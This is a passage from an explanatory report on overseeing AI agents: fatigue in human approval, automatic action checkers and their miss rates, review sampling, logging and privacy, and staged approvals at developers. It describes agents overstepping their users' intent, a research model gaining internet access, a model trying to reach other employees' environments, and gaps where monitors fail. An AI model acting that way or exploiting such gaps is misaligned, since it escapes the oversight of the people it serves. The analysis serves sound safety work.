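The testers probably scored lower because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a real database, but this does not easily explain the decline within a session. The checker's 89% came from Anthropic's test, which used commands that looked dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that a version of the same product's checker approved more than half of the actions outside an unstated limit. Deleting a colleague's old files, for example, looks like routine cleaning unless the checker has information about who owns them.

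Evidence from real work fits the pattern but is less conclusive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code AI agents submitted to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

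Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving. But they didn't measure the code's quality directly, and the agents received updates during the seven-month study. If the code improved, the reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the file will do.

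### When an approval means something

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This shows that users are willing to say no when they are asked about the work as a whole and can see what the agent intends to do. It does not show that they catch dangerous plans, since a user may reject a plan because it is dull or inefficient.

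Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step in the path, and say a rule should require it when there is a reason to. The rule must also specify what the reviewer sees. If the path already contains a breach, or if a malicious document has steered the agent towards a harmless-looking request, a reviewer who sees only the last step may approve it without knowing about the problem. Anthropic now uses the automatic checker by default for most of its coding customers, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

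If the bank's manager had to answer a "Send report?" prompt at the end of every run, approval would soon become a formality. The manager would have a real decision to make if the request appeared only after a high score and showed that draft 4 names a customer, that the name came from a file the agent opened after the manager approved draft 3, and that the recipient works outside the bank. The manager also needs time to read the message and the authority to hold back the report, even if it is due that afternoon.

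## What does run-by-run review cost, and what does it miss?

The bank's manager can read one report before it goes out. A large customer-service agent might complete a million runs a day, and if each took three minutes to read, people would need 50,000 hours to review one day's runs. A company at that scale needs a program that screens every run and passes the suspicious ones to reviewers.

Suppose a program checks a million runs a day, and one run in 10,000 breaks a rule. The program catches 95% of these 100 violations and misses the other five. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 runs that break no rule, or 9,999. Reviewers therefore receive 10,094 flags a day, of which 95 are real violations. At three minutes per flag, they need about 505 hours, which is an eight-hour day for about 63 people.

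Reviewers spend most of their time on false flags, because harmless runs outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one. A program that caught every violation would add only five flags, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1% would cut the review time to about 55 hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real violation. They would have to dismiss about 105 false flags for each real one, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment had become much worse at spotting dangerous commands after 50 requests.

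### What a random sample can show

The company could instead have people read runs chosen at random. If p is the share of runs that contain a violation, one random run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random runs has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. Reading 10,000 runs raises the chance to 63%, and reading about 30,000 raises it to 95%. At three minutes each, 30,000 runs take 1,500 hours to read and contain three violations on average, so random sampling is a poor way to catch them.

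Sampling is a better way to measure how common violations are. The sample size needed depends on how rare violations are and hardly at all on the size of the deployment, so a company with 100 million runs a day would also need to review about 30,000. If its reviewers find no violations, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. It can spread the review over a month, at 50 reviewer-hours a day, as long as the agent and its work stay much the same.

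The company can also sample unflagged runs to find out what its detector misses, but this takes far longer. In the example, five violations remain among about 990,000 unflagged runs, and reviewers would have to read about 446,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is a good reason to test detectors on collected or invented violations, although these may differ from the ones the detector misses in real use.

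### Why high-stakes runs come first

Suppose 20,000 of the million runs move money or send something outside the company, and these contain 80 of the 100 violations, or one in every 250 runs. The same detector catches 76 of the 80 and wrongly flags 199 harmless runs. Reviewers therefore get 275 flags, and more than a quarter of them are actual violations.

| Daily review | Runs that people read | Hours | Violations found, out of 100 |
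|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | Up to 100 |
| Flags from all runs | 10,094 | 505 | 95 |
| Flags from all runs, with 0.1% false flags | 1,095 | 55 | 95 |
| Random sample of all runs | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3 on average |
| Flags from high-stakes runs | 275 | 14 | 76 |
| Random sample of high-stakes runs | 750 | 38 | 3 on average |

Targeting saves 97% of the work but leaves 20 violations unchecked. It also requires the company to know beforehand which actions can do serious damage.

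Claude Code uses this kind of targeting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without a check. Reading changes nothing, and a developer can review and undo an edit. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automatic checker. In the first stage, a model answers only yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the action at length only if the first stage flags it.

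The second stage reduces false flags but misses more real problems. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

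A low error rate per action can still add up over a run. If a harmless run has 20 checked actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is about 7.7%. That would be about 77,000 of the million runs a day, far too many for people to review. Anthropic avoids most of this work by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, so most false flags lead to a retry rather than taking three minutes of someone's time.

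At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false flags alone could produce a rate that high. Gusto would have to examine the refusals to know how many were justified.

### What recording and checking cost

Recording a run takes little time or storage. In a test on a laptop-class processor, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that writing an audit entry added 76 to 86 microseconds. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a prototype that records and checks an agent's steps. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run, and a compressed record of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes. At that size, a million runs a day would fill about 33 gigabytes in a month. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore,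 a company in this field, and tested the prototype on a single machine.

Agents that read long documents produce much larger records. If each run saved one megabyte, six months of records from the same deployment, at a million runs a day, would take about 180 terabytes. A company running at that scale could afford the storage, but the cost would be noticeable.

More thorough recording can slow down short tasks. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder that captures enough to replay a run, added a fixed 4.56 seconds per run and about half a millisecond for each call it intercepted. Few people would notice the delay in a ten-minute task, but a one-second command would take more than five times as long.

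Organisations may have more trouble finding records than storing them. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites one survey in which half the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within a business day, and another in which only 38% monitored their AI traffic from end to end. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use these figures to argue for a monitoring system they have designed but not built.

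Checking a run takes much longer than recording it if a language model does the checking. *VIGIL* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the written rules that come with their skills. It took 4.38 seconds per run on average, and a single call to a language model accounted for 92.5% of that time. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, is far faster. *MCAIR* (2026) used one that took less than 0.2 milliseconds per model call once the software had captured that activity. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model cannot add its own.

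*AgentForesight* (2026) reports the cost of having a model audit an agent as it works. The strongest paid model in the comparison cost $2.97 per 1,000 checks and took about 26 seconds per check. At a million runs a day, checking each run once would cost about $3,000 a day. If each run had 20 steps, checking after every step would cost about $59,000 a day and, if the agent had to wait each time, would add more than eight minutes to each run. A small model built for auditing took about one second per check on a single data-centre chip, so twelve such chips could check each day's million runs once. By comparison, 505 hours of human review a day would cost about $20,000 at an assumed $40 an hour.

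Developers that screen all their customers' traffic now need much less computation to do it. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic puts the extra computation for the next generation at about 1%. In that system, a lightweight probe screens every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines only those the probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would still refuse about 500 of them.

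These savings have drawbacks. As *Exstill* points out, the stronger classifier examines only what the first one flags, so it can't catch anything the first one misses. OpenAI likewise uses small classifiers to decide which traffic its slower, reasoning-based safety model should assess, and sometimes sends the user an answer before that assessment is finished. This keeps the service fast, but the safety model can't block an answer that has already been sent.

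Monitoring for misaligned behaviour is more expensive. OpenAI does it whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect. If that trend continues, developers may have to spend more on monitoring for the same protection.

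### Run records and privacy

A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about delaying a loan payment may mention an illness or a divorce. The run record will contain that message and any account details the agent looked up. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite the European Data Protection Board's view that even innocuous-looking prompts often contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it.

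Investigators, by contrast, want logs kept, because nobody knows in advance which run will lead to a complaint or which detail will matter. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers often delete their own copies sooner. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and let approved customers choose to have nothing kept. Google's standard period was 90 days, with 60 days for certain powerful models. A hospital that asks its provider to keep nothing protects its patients from one possible leak, but it must keep its own records if it wants to investigate a mistake.

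Review also intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the opening example, reviewers read 9,999 harmless runs every day because of false flags. If they review only high-stakes runs, that number falls to 199. A more accurate detector therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour.

Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is still unclear whether privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

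One remedy is to store only hashes of the text, which are enough to check a document that someone produces later. But nobody can read or replay a run from hashes alone, so Rhodes and Kang's system also needs the saved inputs for a replay. Hashing also gives little protection to short, predictable data. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the bank mixed a secret value into the calculation. A sensible compromise would be to keep hashes for years and the full text for a few weeks, or longer for runs that someone has flagged or complained about.

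The bank can also restrict access by encrypting the full records, letting reviewers open only flagged runs, and logging every time someone opens one. This limits casual snooping, but a thief could still steal the sensitive data, or a court could order the bank to hand it over. Automatic checkers can also work with less data. Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent reads. Anthropic chose this mainly to keep malicious text away from the checker. As a result, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

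Aggregate analysis uses many records but publishes only totals. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Using only these accounts protected everyone who had not agreed, but it weakened the evidence, because users who share their data may differ from those who do not. People who approve actions by hand may also be doing riskier work, and the data excluded sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

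### When the operator does not cooperate

All these checks depend on someone being willing, or legally obliged, to run them. Ansari examined how much they could achieve without that cooperation, and lists twenty mechanisms that act when people use a model. Six monitor use, for instance by counting the tokens in each request or tracing requests to an account. Seven help verify what happened, for instance by signing an agent's tool calls. The other seven enforce limits and include output filters, request caps and procedures for suspending customers.

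Fifteen of the twenty build on technology that a major provider already sells or operates, but that doesn't mean a regulator could rely on them. Providers already count tokens to bill their customers, but a government using those counts to enforce a rule would have to trust the provider. Of the other five, Ansari expects two to be ready within two to three years. Two more, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, need much more research, and such proofs are still far too slow for large models. The last, monitoring the energy each request uses, is speculative.

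Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains or modifies the model. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with little skill or money, and three adequate against a user with the resources of a state.

None of the 20 measures was adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Ansari rated 17 inadequate, mostly because such a state can run the model in its own data centres, where it controls the meters, filters and logs. The other three got a partial rating. Two of them, signed tool calls and attestation from protected hardware, use cryptographic keys that are hard to forge, although a state might steal or compromise them. The third limits how fast a customer can send requests. That rating seems too high, because a state with its own computers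 and a copy of the weights would not need to send requests to a provider.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. Ansari based them on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated 22 May 2026, and confirmed each feature by searching for keywords rather than reading every document in full. A second person rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed exactly with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

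Nobody has repeated the ratings against adversaries, and Ansari doubts some of them. Reports of a model's test results, for example, get the maximum score for exposing a retrained model, even though whoever retrained it could skip the tests or report false results. The finding about states is easier to accept than the exact counts, because whoever owns the computers can switch off almost any check that runs on them.

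Someone who runs released weights on a private machine is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Retraining a model does not by itself remove a hosting company's filters and logs, but they cannot cover a private run because the company never receives it.

A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can still record every run and check every email, and a regulator can require it to. That requirement would do little to stop a criminal who has the same weights.

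Email scanners and similar defences still work against that criminal, but they do not help when the answer itself causes the harm, as with dangerous technical advice that the user never sends anywhere. Ansari looks to controls on computer chips and on exports of hardware and model weights to address those cases and hostile states.

### Harms that no single run reveals

Even a perfect review of each run can miss a harm that arises only from several runs together. *Magnet* (2026) points out that many systems for detecting misuse assume that a harmful request will appear within a single conversation. But someone may split a harmful project into requests that each have an ordinary use, so a reviewer who sees only one has no good reason to refuse it.

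*Magnet* links sessions that belong to the same user and assesses them together, but it doesn't cover activity spread over several accounts. To connect those accounts, a provider would need more information about who its customers are, and perhaps data from other providers, since the accounts may be with different companies. The provider would also have to keep records of harmless-looking sessions long enough to compare them, which conflicts with deleting such records early.

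Reviewing individual decisions can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 27% of equally qualified women. Each rejection comes with a plausible reason, because most applicants of either sex are unsuccessful. Among 100 men and 100 women, chance often produces a gap of six percentage points, so the results would not show whether the tool was biased. Among 10,000 of each, chance would almost never produce a gap of three points, but by then the tool would have shortlisted 300 fewer women than men.

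To find the gap, someone has to compare results across thousands of runs and know the applicants' sex. An employer that deletes this information to protect privacy, or never collects it, cannot make the comparison. An employer could instead store it separately from the applications, keep it from the people and programs that make hiring decisions, and use it only to calculate totals.

Somebody must also have enough data to detect a gap. An employer with 200 applicants a year could not detect one of three points, but a vendor with 500 such customers could pool 100,000 applications. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disproportionately rejected applicants because of age, race and disability. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, Workday argued that it was only a software provider, while employers assumed that the vendor was handling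 compliance. Under that arrangement, each employer could review its own decisions one by one without anyone comparing them all.

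## How can approvals at different levels be combined?

The confusion over compliance in the Workday case suggests that an approval at one level helps people at the next only if they know what it covered and whether it still applies.

Suppose the bank approved its report-writing agent in January. It relied on the developer's tests of the model and on its own tests of the agent with a particular system prompt, filter, set of tools and collection of documents. If any of these has changed by June, some of the evidence will be about an earlier version of the agent.

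| Change since January | Developer's tests of the model | Bank's tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The provider switches to a new model version | Repeat | Repeat |
| The bank trains the model further | Repeat | Repeat |
| The bank rewrites the system prompt | Still describe the model | Repeat tests of behaviour |
| The bank gives the agent an outside mailbox | Still describe the model | Repeat tests for leaks |
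| The bank updates the documents the agent searches | Still describe the model | Repeat tests of accuracy |
| The bank corrects a typing error in the staff manual | Still valid | Still valid |

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but expensive, so organisations reuse old results.

### When old evidence still counts

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when a stored test result can stand in for a new one. It must meet six conditions:

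1. It has a valid signature from someone authorised to sign that test.
2. The rules for the test, including its list of inputs, are the same as before.
3. The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every input on the list has the same hash as when the test ran.
5. The result has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

A release gate, a program that allows or holds each new version, checks these conditions for every mandatory test. A separate program, the planner, chooses which tests to repeat. The gate does not use the planner's output, so a planning mistake can cause delay or extra work but cannot cause the release of a version that lacks a valid result.

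Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine manipulations and faults, such as editing a failed result or letting the model's own team sign its test. The full gate stopped eight. A gate that mainly checked signatures stopped three, and one that relied on the planner stopped one. In the case that passed all three gates, someone had changed the definition of the groups compared in a fairness test. Nobody had listed that definition as an input, so the old result still met the fourth condition.

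Reusing results leads to the same decision as repeating every test only if the lists include everything that could change a result. The same inputs must also lead to the same decision, which is hard to ensure with a language model because it may answer the same question differently each time. The bank would need to apply a statistical rule, such as an error rate below 5% in 1,000 trials, to both old and new results.

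To see how often the lists are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control. This tool divides building a model into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. It repeats a stage only when something on that stage's list changes or an earlier stage has to run again. The researchers compared each stage's list with the code and settings the stage appeared to use.

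| Rule for repeating stages | Stage runs avoided | Changes after which an outdated result was reused | Same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the project's own lists | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code to the lists automatically | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also add the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
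| Repeat everything after a change to code, settings or environment that no list covers | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If they had relied on their own lists, 31% of projects would have reused an outdated result at least once. Many of the missing inputs were harmless. In a manual check of 40 cases, 36 really were missing an input, but only 14 involved a change that plausibly altered the result. Approvals depend on evaluation results, which were the most likely to be outdated. Of the evaluation stages reused, 4.9% were out of date.

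One of the projects estimates home values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its staff corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have kept them from falling below 1. The line affected statistics on how fairly the system valued different homes. Because the script was not on the list, the tool would have kept the old statistics. The staff added the scripts to the lists that August. The replay found outdated results after 83 of the 264 changes made before that update and none of the 141 made after it.

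Another safeguard is to repeat a random sample of the reused stages. Repeating 10% of them and fixing each missing input when it was found reduced the number of changes with outdated results by at most 22%, because new gaps kept appearing. Automatically listing imported code from the start reduced that number by 87%.

These rates may not apply to companies, because many public projects are coursework or hobbies and most saved changes are not releases. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages, but only three gave a clean comparison, and the output had changed in one of those.

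Because the bank rents its model, it cannot hash the provider's weights or hidden instructions, only its own prompt and filter. Unless the provider reliably reports which version answered, the bank's list will be incomplete.

### Three audits that inform one another

The bank also needs evidence from people with access it lacks. In a proposal first published in 2023, Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi divide this work into three audits. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. A model audit tests the model's abilities and limits after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

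Each audit's findings should shape the other audits. For instance, a governance auditor might find that the developer kept poor records of where its training data came from. The model auditor would then have reason to test whether the model repeats personal details from that data. If it does, the bank's auditor would look for such details in finished reports and tell the developer about any it found.

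Mökander and colleagues argue that all three audits are necessary but give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. They leave open who should carry out the audits and how to make sure anyone acts on the findings. They also point out that people continually retrain and republish open models, so an auditor may not know which version to examine.

By late 2026, parts of all three audits existed, but mostly under separate arrangements. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered both the company's safeguards and its models. EU law will require a conformity assessment for high-risk applications, and it already requires many model developers to inform the companies that build on their models. Information is less certain to pass from deployers back to model developers, because a deployer's duty to report a dangerous high-risk system does not mention the developer of the underlying model.

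### What aviation, banking and medicine do

In aviation, a regulator issues a type certificate for an aircraft design, so it does not have to examine the whole design again for every aircraft. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate and regular inspections. Investigators can use flight recorder data from individual flights to trace an accident to the design, and the regulator can then order changes to every aircraft of that type. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the type worldwide in March 2019. The US regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after changes to its software and pilot training.

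Aviation also has rules for when an approval lapses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules for tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. A tool stays approved if it, its requirements and its surroundings all stay the same. If only the surroundings change, the company must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool changes, the company must work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest. Zietsman wants system prompts and other documents that govern agents to state what would invalidate them. Zietsman is promoting a framework for writing such documents, but a bank could adopt this idea without the framework.

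The comparison with aircraft fails in several ways. Engineers can trace each line of the most critical flight software to a requirement, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. An aircraft type has one main purpose and known operating limits, whereas a general-purpose model may write bank reports in one deployment and search for software flaws in another. A regulator can ground every aircraft of a type but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

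Banks already have rules for statistical models, such as models that predict which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for documentation, independent validation and continued monitoring. In *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, Nagaraj (2026) argues that this approach suits models that stay fixed or change slowly, and that it involves evaluating each one separately. Several models that keep learning from a shared signal could each stay within their own limits while drifting in the same direction.

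Nagaraj also derives a condition for such a group to remain stable:

γ < α / |λ|

Here α is how strongly each model returns to its normal state, and γ is how strongly the models influence one another. λ depends on the pattern of influence and reflects how strongly the models can push one another apart. For five models with α = 0.1, the limit on γ is 0.40 if all influence one another equally, but only 0.10 if every influence runs through one central model. Validating the five models separately would not reveal this difference.

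Nagaraj tested the formula on simulated equations, not on trained language models, and most deployed models do not update their own weights. A simpler version of the problem also affects models that do not update themselves. If a bank uses one rented model for loans, fraud checks and customer complaints, an update by the provider can change how the model handles all three on the same day, long before the next validation.

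Medical regulation is more flexible about planned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make to an AI device and the performance standards the device must keep meeting. For example, the maker of a tool that detects fractures on X-rays might get advance approval to retrain it on new images if it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

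This works because the device has a defined use and a measurable result. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use that an update might affect, and no single score covers them all. The method would suit individual deployments better. The bank could approve each quarter's new figures and small wording changes to the prompt in advance, but require a new review before anyone adds a tool or switches models.

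### OpenAI's staged approvals

OpenAI introduced a system of staged approvals in 2026 after failures in its own tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

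OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the procedures that followed. During research, models stay in closed environments, and frontier training has no live internet access. When employees start to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When customers get it, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

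OpenAI also wants each frontier training run to have a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the run's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a goal for now and says it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

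If something goes wrong, staff can stop a job through a central system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the control system fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time before the decision, so the system depends on monitors that notice the problem. In those 35 seconds, 1,000 agents that each act once every five seconds could take 7,000 more actions.

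These procedures are closer to a combined system than a single pre-release test is, because evidence from research and staff use can inform the release decision. But OpenAI sets the standards, writes the safety case and decides whether the model moves to the next stage. An outside reviewer would need access to all three steps to judge how strict they are.

The framework OpenAI published in May to meet EU and Californian requirements also has a rule for outdated evidence. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must update its documents if a model's abilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. The rule covers two of the main ways an approval goes out of date, but someone still has to decide which changes are material.

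### When controls on use can replace controls on hardware

OpenAI's halt system works through software. Governments could also put controls into the chips and data centres that models run on. Ansari matches nine of the twenty controls on use with hardware controls that do a similar job. For example, he pairs a provider's ability to suspend a model's service with an off-switch built into a chip.

In Ansari's analysis, the hardware controls apply mainly to training. One kind of control can replace the other if most of the activity the government wants to regulate takes place at the stage where that control applies, and if developers have little scope to swap computation during training for computation during use.

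Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability after 10^26 training operations. If a developer could get the same ability from 10^24 operations by letting the model work much longer on each answer, a control on large training runs would not cover the smaller run. If the control were instead a limit on computation per answer, the developer could avoid it by training the model further.

The second condition therefore looks doubtful for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and governments would need controls at both stages. Three of Ansari's other controls on use cannot replace hardware controls, because they depend on them. For example, a rule that keeps a model's work inside one country needs reliable evidence of where the chips are. Ansari reached these conclusions by comparing lists of controls, and nobody has tested whether the matched pairs cover the same cases.

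### How a run can reopen an approval

Laws often include no process for learning from failures. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) criticised rules that legislators write once and leave unchanged for years. They called for binding minimum standards that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They acknowledged that frequent revision creates uncertainty for companies and gives industry more chances to influence the rules.

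The same approach can apply to individual approvals. Many developers' safety policies already set times for repeating tests, including after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a fixed timetable is not enough if an agent breaks into another company's system the day after a test. Developers would have to report some such failures to California as critical incidents, but that duty does not require them to test the model again.

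An approval could therefore state in advance which events reopen it. For rare but tolerable errors, the trigger can be a number of errors in a given period. Suppose the bank approved its agent on the assumption that one run in 100,000 sends a customer's data to the wrong person, and the agent makes 100,000 runs a month. If that rate is correct, four or more errors will occur by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If the rate has risen fivefold, four or more will occur in about 73% of months. Four errors in a month would be a reasonable trigger for a new review, as long as the bank finds most of the errors. A single break-in or death should be enough to trigger one.

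The cause of a failure should determine which approval to reopen. In the June leak, the mail program sent a draft that the filter had not checked. That is a fault in the bank's deployment, which the bank can correct without involving other customers. If the model had instead ignored a clear instruction, the bank should have told the developer, which could then have looked for the same behaviour elsewhere. A single odd run at one bank is weak evidence of a fault in the model, but similar reports from 50 customers would give the developer good reason to test it again.

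Records of failed runs can also help to test a repair. OpenAI recreated a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments, so an outside reviewer might have judged the severity differently. Replaying known failures also gives little evidence about new ones. To regain approval, a developer should pass both the old cases and new tests that the people who built the repair have not seen.
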